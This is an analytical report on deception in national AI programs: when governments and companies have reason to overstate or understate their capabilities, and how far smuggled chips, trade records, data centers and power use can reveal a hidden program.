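When inspectors see only part of an AI program, assessors must still judge whether its owner would rather have outsiders overestimate or underestimate the rest. Motive is the first item on the deception checklists, but analysts misjudged it in Iraq, where they saw a reason to hide weapons and overlooked the reason to seem armed. An AI program may have both a company and a government behind it, each speaking to several audiences, which makes the direction of any deception even harder to judge.

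### When states reveal a secret capability

Some military capabilities stop working once the enemy understands them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making the submarines quieter. Then a spy ring told Moscow, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the resulting dilemma. A weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anybody, but proving that it exists may help the enemy defeat it, and a claim without proof may not be believed.

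In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), the political scientists Green and Long expect a state's choice to hide or disclose a military capability to depend on whether rivals could build the same thing and how easily they could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a program in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it targeted fairly cheaply, so Washington had strong reason to keep it secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. Other countries could intercept such traffic too, and the Soviet air defense force was unlikely to overhaul its communications soon. Green and Long conclude that long peacetime rivalries make such disclosures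 more likely than scholars had thought.

A government can also reveal what a weapon does and lie about how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical details. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Part of this account comes from a man who helped run the campaign, and the Soviets might have failed to counter stealth even without the deception.

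The same conditions give a rough forecast for AI. A government would hide that a model has found a way into a particular foreign network, because the network's owner could close the hole after learning of it. A general lead in AI is harder to counter, and if rivals are only months behind, they will soon match it, so a government has less to lose by showing it off. Governments are therefore likely to advertise strong models while concealing specific uses and training methods. The stealth case suggests that an assessor should judge separately whether a system works and whether the official explanation of its success is true.

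### Dual-use technology shelters deceivers and makes honest owners secretive

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, but some are much easier to use as cover than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts technologies by two features. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, judging by the technology's appearance, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but a net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like a weapon for catching satellites. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing can learn about many others.

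Low distinguishability makes deception easier because a military project can pass as a civilian one. It also means that other states need closer inspection, but states are unwilling to allow this when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They classified 24 weapon technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on nearly all those in this zone, including drones and cyber weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons because spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. It also said that inspections would expose too much about American space systems. Three years later it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspectors into missile sites.

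Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie in its code and because both armies and businesses will use AI for almost everything. Their evidence does not cover AI, so this is a forecast, and they made the classifications themselves. Daley puts large computing clusters in between, because they are big, fixed and visible, like missile silos, but one cluster may serve both a chatbot and an intelligence agency.

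On the MOM checklist, low distinguishability belongs under opportunity because it makes lying easier without giving anyone a reason to lie. Integration does supply a motive, but honest owners have it too, which is one more reason to treat a refusal of access as weak evidence of deception.

### Why the threat of sabotage rewards playing down

The clearest reason for a state to understate its AI is to avoid sabotage by rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of an AI data company, considers what would happen if one country approached superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals would fear that the country might dominate them, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone, so they would try to disable the project.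 The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and proposes it as a way to keep the peace.

The attacks would begin with spying and then escalate. Agents or hackers could quietly spoil a training run, then openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centers and threats to targets unrelated to AI would come last. Under MAIM, a project becomes a target once "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. To prevent mistakes, the proposal includes agreed warnings, data centers far from cities, and inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

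If a rival would attack an AI project it believes is too advanced, the state running the project can protect it by making it look less advanced than it is. Jason Ross Arnold raises this objection to deterrence in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that spreading such disinformation would be rational, even though it would make deterrence less stable if the rival discovered it. Arnold also doubts that chips and data centers are reliable signs of progress, which would make the deception easier.

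A simple comparison shows when understating pays. Let s₁ be the chance of sabotage if a rival sees the true capability, s₀ the chance if the rival believes the lower one, and L the loss from sabotage. Looking weak gives up some benefit, B, such as prestige. The lie also has a chance x of exposure, which would bring an extra cost C. Understating pays if

(s₁ − s₀)L > B + xC.

Suppose a lie cuts the chance of sabotage from 30 percent to 5 percent. The state would lose 100 (L) if sabotaged, gives up 10 (B) by lying, and would lose another 50 (C) if the lie were exposed. With a 20 percent chance of exposure, the state can expect to save 25 and lose 20 by lying, so it lies. If inspections raise the chance of exposure to 40 percent, the expected loss from lying rises to 30, and the state is better off not lying.

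Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that visibility would be poor in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also expects racing to encourage secrecy, and Daley notes that a leader that thinks its lead could become decisive has no reason to warn rivals. But a threat that grows with apparent capability adds to s₁, which gives a new reason to look weak. Their better answer is that MAIM would press states to accept inspection, which raises x. However, *Superintelligence Strategy* itself says its most promising kind of inspection, in which AI systems would report only whether a site obeys the rules, is speculative.

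*Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) argues that the reasoning is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, yet the threat is supposed to let it see violations. Any openness obtained by coercion would also need the closest scrutiny. The paper adds that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. This objection weakens Arnold's, because there is less reason to lie when L is small. If L is 50 in the example, understating saves only 12.5 and isn't worthwhile even without inspections.

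Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that protects its project against attack, rejects demands for openness and ignores repeated warnings would confirm its hostile intentions. Together, these actions would be stronger evidence than a single refusal, but how strong depends on what an honest state would risk by being open. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they accepted that inspection would show Moscow they weren't building a bomb and so make an attack less likely. They could accept inspection because nuclear plants reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. A government whose AI data centers also do intelligence work might not be able to accept it.

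A country may have reason to reassure others even if it doesn't fear attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could calm governments that fear an American monopoly on powerful AI, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how models behave. A leading country could calm them more easily by understating its lead.

### Deterrence, prestige and export controls

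Governments also have reason to exaggerate. A state that looks strong may deter an attack, attract allies and draw investment to its companies. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, describes peacetime rivalry as a contest of impressions before many audiences, including voters, allies and enemies. He recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennas on deck in plain view, while American ships kept their missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more formidable, though the American ones were better.

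A government may also want a rival to waste money. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken observes that a state can reveal part of a new weapon so that competitors spend on defenses against something they only half understand. This works even if the weapon falls short of its reputation. With AI, the partial disclosure could be a demonstration video or a single benchmark score.

Export controls can give a government reason to overstate or understate its AI progress. Chinese officials could try to weaken the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China by making Chinese AI seem to thrive without them, so that the controls look futile. They could also make Chinese AI seem to lag far behind, which would reduce pressure to tighten the controls. An American chip maker gains when smuggling looks rare, and an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers gains when China looks both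 close behind and dependent on smuggled chips.

A company that has obtained barred chips has a plainer reason to hide them. Outsiders who believe that it trained a strong model on few chips will credit it with unusually efficient algorithms. If DeepSeek hid barred chips, as alleged, its research looked better than it was, and an accurate assessment would have required both raising the estimate of its hardware and lowering the estimate of its algorithmic efficiency.

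### What companies want each audience to believe

Investors in AI companies pay for expected future abilities, so a company raising money has reason to exaggerate. Many countries punish false statements to investors, but these laws protect investors less well against optimistic forecasts. Customers can try a released model themselves, which limits how long a company can overstate its abilities, but they see its failures only one at a time. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) finds that developers face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures in classified and adversarial settings, and that governments have their own reasons to conceal which models they use there and how they judge them.

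A company usually gains by making its systems look safe to regulators, especially where a dangerous capability would bring extra legal duties. It may also exaggerate the harm rules would do. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups thought the European Union's AI Act would slow innovation, and 16 percent were considering stopping AI work or moving abroad. The answers may have been sincere, but the start-ups lost nothing by giving them and stood to benefit if lawmakers believed them.

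A company most wants to hide its methods from its rivals, although it may want to exaggerate its lead to discourage them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that details about unreleased models can reveal a company's strategy and how it divides its computing power. It suggests telling auditors and regulators first, informing the public after a short delay, and giving summaries instead of exact figures. A company that fears only its rivals should find this acceptable, so its response can also help analysts judge its motive.

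Recruits want to work where progress is fastest and computing power is most plentiful, so a company has reason to overstate both. Many recruits know people who already work at the company, so large exaggerations are risky.

Critics often dismiss a company's warnings about the dangers of its own model as marketing. When OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, citing possible misuse, some researchers suspected it wanted publicity. A dangerous model sounds like a powerful one, so a warning may attract investors while making the company seem candid to regulators. Strict safety rules could also burden smaller competitors more than the company that asked for them.

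The charge that companies' warnings about their own models are advertising has weaknesses. Warnings can frighten customers and invite expensive regulation. Scientists with no model to sell, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, have voiced similar fears. A company that sincerely feared its model would also say much the same as one that wanted attention, so a motive alone can't show whether a warning is sincere. An assessor learns more from whether the company names a specific ability that outsiders can test, and whether it accepts a loss, for example by delaying a profitable release. An assessor who dismissed all such warnings as advertising would miss any that were true.

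### A motive that everyone shares

The table lists the most likely direction for each actor and audience. These are tendencies, and most have exceptions.

| Actor | Audience | Likely direction | What the actor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government with a leading AI program | Rivals able to sabotage it | Play down | Less risk of attack or of a crash program in response |
| Any government | Rivals it wants to deter | Exaggerate results, hide methods | Caution on the rival's part |
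| Any government | Allies, investors, its own public | Exaggerate | Prestige and money |
| Government under export controls | The government that imposed them | Either | Controls that look futile, or no need for tighter ones |
| Company | Investors | Exaggerate | Cheaper capital |
| Company | Customers | Exaggerate skill, hide failures | Sales |
| Company | Regulators | Play down danger, exaggerate the cost of rules | Fewer duties |
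| Company | Rivals | Hide methods, sometimes exaggerate the lead | A longer lead |
| Company | Recruits | Exaggerate progress and computing power | Better staff |
| Company with barred chips | Export control officials | Hide compute | No penalties |

One company can appear in six rows, with reasons to look stronger to some audiences and weaker or safer to others, but it may not be able to keep a claim meant for one audience from reaching another. A boast that helps the company attract investors also reaches foreign intelligence agencies, and under MAIM it could make the company's data centers a target, a risk its country shares.

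The table also shows why motive is a poor way to detect deception. Suppose ten companies are seeking investment and two of them are exaggerating. All ten would gain by exaggerating, so an assessor who treated motive as evidence would accuse eight honest companies. Since honest and dishonest companies are equally likely to have the motive, its likelihood ratio is one. Knowing the motive still helps the assessor decide what kind of lie to look for. It also helps in ranking parties when some have a motive and others don't, such as a leader who fears sabotage and a distant follower who has little to lose. But ranking states this way requires knowing who leads, which the leader may be hiding.

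A change in motive, like the one in India in 1998, is more useful than a constant one because the assessor can compare an actor's statements before and after it. For example, an AI company that plans to sell shares could start making bolder claims about its unreleased models. Honest companies also publicize more before a sale, so the assessor would have to check whether the claims changed more than the evidence did.

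Statements that go against a motive deserve extra weight, but how much depends on the audience. DeepSeek's admission that V4 trailed the best models could only hurt the company with customers, which makes the admission look honest. But an official in Washington might suspect that the company wanted to seem harmless while the United States was deciding how strictly to control chips. CAISI's tests found a longer lag than DeepSeek admitted, which counts against that suspicion.

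An assessor can also ask for the accounts given to different audiences. For example, a company might tell investors that its next model will do the work of experienced programmers, and tell a regulator that the same model can't conduct AI research without help. Both statements could be accurate, because writing software and directing research are different skills. The assessor can ask for the test results behind each claim without accusing anyone of lying.

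## Whether the chips and data centers of a large AI program can be hidden

Many people who don't work for an AI program's owner are involved in supplying its chips and power. Factories make the chips, freight companies carry them, customs officers record them and utilities supply the power. Anyone who wants to conceal the hardware has to hide it from these people or mislead them. The smuggling of American AI chips into China is the best-documented attempt, because governments, journalists and research groups have all tried to measure it.

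The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Each step gave Chinese buyers more reason to buy smuggled chips.

### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and progress. It estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of all the compute in China, about 3 percent of the world's, and roughly what the American AI company xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

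Epoch AI made two estimates of the total number of chips smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on chips reaching users in China. The first starts with 12 alleged cases involving about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two of these cases account for almost 90 percent of the total. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, although Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it cataloged the company's sites. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site Ahead of Senate Export*, and the United States put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

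Epoch AI then corrected for false allegations, for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form,

total = (alleged amount × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports) / share of smuggling that came to light.

Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumed that between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips did, since they could be in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not check. The midpoints of these two ranges and the full amounts for the other ten cases add up to about 191,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the reports are 80 percent accurate, which lowers the figure to about 153,000. The total number smuggled also depends on what share came to light.

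| Share of smuggling that came to light | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain input, gave a median of 530,000 for this side and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the undetected share. The central value, a 25 percent detection rate, rests partly on studies finding that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and about 33 percent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI reasoned that the detection rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can also reconstruct earlier shipments.

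The comparison is reasonable but imprecise, because nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI gives the upper end as 80 percent in its main text and 60 percent in a note. A single rate is also crude, because investigators have probably found a larger share of the big schemes than of the small ones. A scheme worth billions involves more documents and witnesses than a merchant with 60 chips.

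The estimate from the Chinese side multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each handles. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so dealers advertise them and talk to reporters. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for that year, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. The resulting estimate has a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

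The two sides agree fairly well, but they draw on several of the same cases. For example, the Financial Times reported that dealers sold $1 billion worth of restricted chips in about three months of 2025, and some of those chips may have been in the servers that prosecutors described in the Supermicro case.

### How the other estimates compare

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The analysts used reports from six news outlets and also found 132 Chinese online listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100 chips, but the analysts called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

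Epoch AI estimated about 169,000 chips for the same year. The two estimates differ more in computing power, with Epoch AI's at 159,000 H100 equivalents and the other at 103,000, because Epoch AI thinks smugglers carried fewer of the older A100 chips.

The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a third estimate, 452,000 H100e through 2025. The three estimates are similar but not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's work. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

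Estimates of the number of smuggled chips depend heavily on law enforcement. News of the charges in the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents, although no additional chips had been smuggled.

Counting only what documents prove gives tiny totals. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade. Its totals are less than 1 percent of the value in the Supermicro case alone, so public procurement and shipping records by themselves are a very weak test for hidden chips.

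### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records

Trade statistics depend less on who gets caught, because two governments record the same shipment. Isabel Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the two sets of records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the trade were legal and both countries counted it the same way, the figures would roughly agree. The $3.2 billion gap is an incongruity in Whaley's sense, and a smuggler would have trouble controlling both countries' records to hide it.

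Several innocent explanations are possible, some much better than others. Countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports, and shipments that leave in December may arrive in January. Neither effect comes close to explaining a sixfold difference.

A stronger explanation is that customs offices often record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the country where they go next. Malaysia makes many servers. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn had mass-produced server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor since 2023, and that Supermicro's new capacity there could produce 5,000 racks a month. If a Hong Kong distributor buys a Malaysian server and resells it to Shanghai, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. Equipment that only passes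 through a Malaysian free-trade zone may also be missing from the export figures, and the two customs offices may classify the same machine differently.

Smuggling explains the direction of the gap well, because the exporter has more reason to lie than the importer. According to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), Malaysia has required permits since 2025 to export or transship advanced American AI chips. In October 2026 its customs officers stopped 30 servers, worth about $12 million, that the shipper had declared as electric components. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reported at least five seizures linked to one network, worth more than $25 million in total. Officials did not name the destination. If such a shipment reached an importer in China who declared it correctly,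 it would produce this kind of gap.

Importers may also lie about what a shipment contains. The Chinese company Shanghai Kezhan disclosed that it had 32 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips at a data center in Shanghai. IBTimes UK reported that in May 2025 it received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis". That would be about $340,000 for each of the 32 servers. CNAS cites a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100 chips, which implies about $400,000 for a server with eight chips. The similar prices suggest that the shipment contained the AI servers, but nobody has established what was in it. If importers mislabel AI servers, the $3.8 billion is too low and the gap understates the smuggling.

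Juniewicz claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling, but so are many patterns in honest trade. An analyst could judge how strongly the gap suggests smuggling by comparing it with the records for laptops, which nobody needs to smuggle, and for servers before 2022. The analyst could also add Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore and see how much the gap shrinks. If the gap opened only for servers, and only as export controls tightened, it would be hard to explain by recordkeeping.

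At the Supermicro case's price of $2.5 billion for about 141,000 H100e, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Some of these chips may also be in the known cases, so the two figures can't be added.

In November 2026 Bloomberg News reported that a borrower had pledged an Nvidia GB300 rack as collateral for a bank loan in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once claimed that such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. The rack's serial number was in the loan documents, and a public warranty database linked it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte traced the rack to a Malaysian customer that had received it legally in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found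 In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

The borrower had good reason to hide the rack from American officials, but it had to identify the rack to a bank that was lending against it. Finding one rack of 72 chips confirms the route but does not show how many chips have moved along it.

### Who could distort each channel

Sources of information about chips differ a good deal in their access to the facts and in who could manipulate them, both of which the MOSES questions cover.

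| Channel | Direct access to the facts | Who could distort it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records | Officers see the paperwork and open few crates | Shippers, with false descriptions and values | Too few chips |
| Indictments | Prosecutors can demand documents and question witnesses | The accusing government, which chooses its cases | Too much in some single cases, too little in total |
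| Interviews with dealers | Dealers know their own stock | Dealers who boast to attract buyers | Often too many chips |
| Satellite images | Good for buildings, none for the chips inside | Owners, to a small extent | Sites accurate, chips uncertain |
| Loan documents | Borrower and lender can both inspect the equipment | Borrowers who inflate their collateral | Accurate for a few machines |

Customs records are the easiest to falsify. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* noted that some valuable shipments in the C4ADS data listed no weight, freight or insurance and had suspiciously round values. A false entry is often itself a clue, though honest shippers also round numbers.

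Indictments are better evidence, though courts have not yet tested most of these charges. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that $2.5 billion worth of chips went to the front company, but they explicitly say only that $510 million worth reached China. They work for the government that wrote the export controls and wants to show that it enforces them. C4ADS is not neutral either, because it gets most of its funding from the US government.

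Interviews with chip dealers are easy to overvalue because dealers know the trade at first hand. But several dealers may offer the same chips, a dealer can advertise stock that does not exist yet, and small dealers gain by sounding large. These interviews matter most to Epoch AI's estimate from the Chinese side, which was higher than the estimate from the export side.

### What buildings and electricity reveal

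Large data centers are much harder to hide than the chips inside them. They need power lines, substations and rows of cooling equipment, all visible from above, and the heat they release can show up in infrared images.

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. Running 500,000 of them takes about 700 megawatts, as much as a large power plant produces. The newer B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 and draws about 1,000 watts, so 200,000 of them could replace the 500,000 H100s on about 400 megawatts. Computing capacity equal to 10,000 H100s would need only 8 to 14 megawatts, about what a medium-sized factory uses. Satellites and power records are therefore a good way to find the largest sites but a poor way to find small ones.

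Power also limits how much computing a known building can do. A site with a 100-megawatt supply could run about 70,000 H100s, or about 50,000 B200s, which have the computing power of 125,000 H100s. An outsider who did not know the type of chip could misjudge the site's computing power by almost a factor of two, but could rule out the equivalent of a million H100s.

Chinese developers have not hidden their buildings very carefully. Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 data centers meant to house more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. About 70 percent of the capacity was to go to one state-owned site. The approvals revealed the locations and the plans, but they are weak evidence that anyone had the chips, because a developer may name chips it only hopes to get. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that a Huawei data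 center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the AI computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

The public record for China is still incomplete. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information. Governments with their own satellites and signals interception presumably know more, though satellite images alone can't distinguish a covert project from ordinary commercial work.

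### How many chips an agreement would miss

Smugglers have gotten chips past one country's export rules. It is harder for assessors to estimate how many chips would stay hidden if the United States and China agreed to track all of them, but two groups have offered figures.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments cooperate to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote a little of the scenario, reports that the group expects monitors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide. Monitors would trace the others they find through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. New chips would go only to licensed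 sites that both countries could audit. The group calculates that a covert project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

The scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100e of the world's roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. The 1.5 percent of chips that are missing would come to 3 million, six times as many. The two figures are consistent only if the missing chips are scattered among many owners and one government can secretly gather just a fraction of them. The group estimates in its supporting analysis that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington clear evidence. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million of the 200 million H100e, so the scenario's 500,000 is toward the low end. A project at the high end would presumably reach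 its goal sooner.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty to halt work on superintelligence. A MIRI researcher wrote that nobody knows how many chips would escape monitoring, but guessed between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents. The guess assumes that leaders fear superintelligence enough to accept invasive inspections. It also relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Owners might hide chips before the treaty took effect or assemble gaming chips into a larger system, but the hidden stock would shrink as chips wore out.

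All these figures are judgments, including those from a simulation. The table compares them with the world stock at the end of 2025, which was about 22 million H100e if Epoch AI's median is 3 percent of it.

| Figure (H100e) | What it describes | Share of the 2025 world stock | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 282,000 | Alleged smuggling cases through 2025 | 1.3% | The allegations being true |
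| 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 | All smuggling into China through 2025 | 1.3% to 7%, median 3% | How much smuggling came to light |
| 10,000 to 500,000 | Chips that a strict treaty would miss | Under 0.1% to 2.3% | Governments accepting invasive inspections |
| 1.5% of all chips | Chips that monitors could not find in AI 2040 | 330,000 H100e in 2025 | Accurate customer records |
| 500,000 | The covert project in AI 2040 | 2.3%, but 0.25% of the 2029 stock | Hidden chips being hard to gather |

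The smuggling estimates are higher than the MIRI guess mainly because smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden. Many run ordinary commercial jobs, and their owners advertise them or borrow against them. The Chinese government could probably find most of them if it wanted to honor a treaty. If it wanted to cheat, these chips would be the obvious ones to hide, because the seller's records end with a buyer in another country.

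Smuggling is a problem for the AI Futures Project's estimate that monitors could find 98.5 percent of chips. If monitors found none of the 660,000 smuggled H100e, they would miss 3 percent of the 2025 stock, twice the share the estimate allows. The same number would be only 0.3 percent of the 200 million H100e expected in 2029. The estimate can hold if smuggling grows much more slowly than the world's supply of chips, or if monitors can trace chips past their first buyer.

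Monitors also can't easily work out the hidden amount by subtraction. In principle,

hidden chips = chips made − chips worn out − chips found.

An error in any of these numbers carries over into the answer. If monitors knew production only to within 2 percent, their total for a stock of 22 million H100e could be off by 440,000, nearly the size of the whole covert project in the scenario. The MIRI researcher knew of no good estimate of how fast chips wear out, and an owner could report working chips as broken.

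Tracking individual chips avoids much of this difficulty. Inspectors with a list of serial numbers can ask to see a particular machine, and reporters needed only one number to follow the rack in Shanghai. CNAS has suggested software that lets owners prove where their chips are. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers signals from servers in known places, and the response time limits how far away it can be. Signals cover about 200 kilometers of optical fiber per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. The method relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. New chips could include the feature, but it would do little to find chips that smugglers had already moved.

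### Small sites, rented chips and Chinese factories

A covert program is easiest to detect from its hardware if it needs one enormous data center, but developers are learning to train a model across several. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips in separate places could together do a large training run, so monitors might have to watch even fairly small data centers. Forty sites with 5,000 B200 chips each would have the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, and each site would draw only about 10 megawatts.

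If a project is divided among forty distant sites, the links between them are much slower than links inside a building, and every site needs staff, suppliers and a cover story. If each site had an independent 5 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one would be exposed would be about 87 percent. Exposure would probably come less from satellites than from employees, suppliers and tax or loan records.

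Algorithm research needs even less hardware. The MIRI researcher cites early work suggesting that developers came up with about two-thirds of recent innovations using less computing power than 16 H100s provide. If that is right, even perfect chip tracking would miss much of this research, though developers must usually test new methods at a larger scale before relying on them.

A program can also use chips it does not own. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can access about 1 million H100e in data centers abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than its estimate for either chips smuggled into China or chips made there. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its smuggling estimate because renting it is generally legal. Cloud companies know who their customers are, but all four large American providers declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves companies based in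 China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could train large models on these chips, because signals take too long to travel. That delay would be a problem for training spread over many rented sites, but it matters much less at a single large site abroad, since training depends on fast connections between the chips, not on their distance from the researchers.

Chips that China makes for itself are the most serious gap in supply-chain tracking because Nvidia's and TSMC's records contain little about them. ChinaTalk estimates the total so far at the equivalent of about 904,000 Nvidia H100s, most of it from Huawei. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei AI chips a year if it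 used all its advanced capacity for them. Huawei is also building its own factories.

Epoch AI expects far less, estimating that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. The two estimates measure different things, since a processor is of little use for AI without fast memory, and two or three companies dominate the supply of that memory. Watching memory shipments may therefore limit the size of a covert program better than watching processor factories, at least until Chinese companies can make enough memory themselves.

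Chip factories are too large to hide, but an outsider cannot see how many working chips they produce. ChinaTalk's estimates for Chinese-made chips range from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100 equivalents. That uncertainty is large enough that an observer who knew the location of every foreign chip in China could still overlook a project the size of the one in AI 2040, unless inspectors were counting chips inside the Chinese factories.

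## Whether a program's capability can be judged from outside

An assessor with a complete count of a country's chips would know how much computing its AI developers could do, but not how good their models were. Two developers with identical data centers can produce very different models if one has better algorithms or cleaner data, neither of which is visible in satellite images.

The best-documented case is DeepSeek, which published detailed accounts of how it trained its V3 and R1 models but did not name its chips in the V4 paper. American officials, rival companies and independent researchers have questioned its costs, its hardware and the origin of its training data. Later evidence has largely resolved some of these disputes, but resolving the others would require access to the company's records.

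### Chips as a measure of progress

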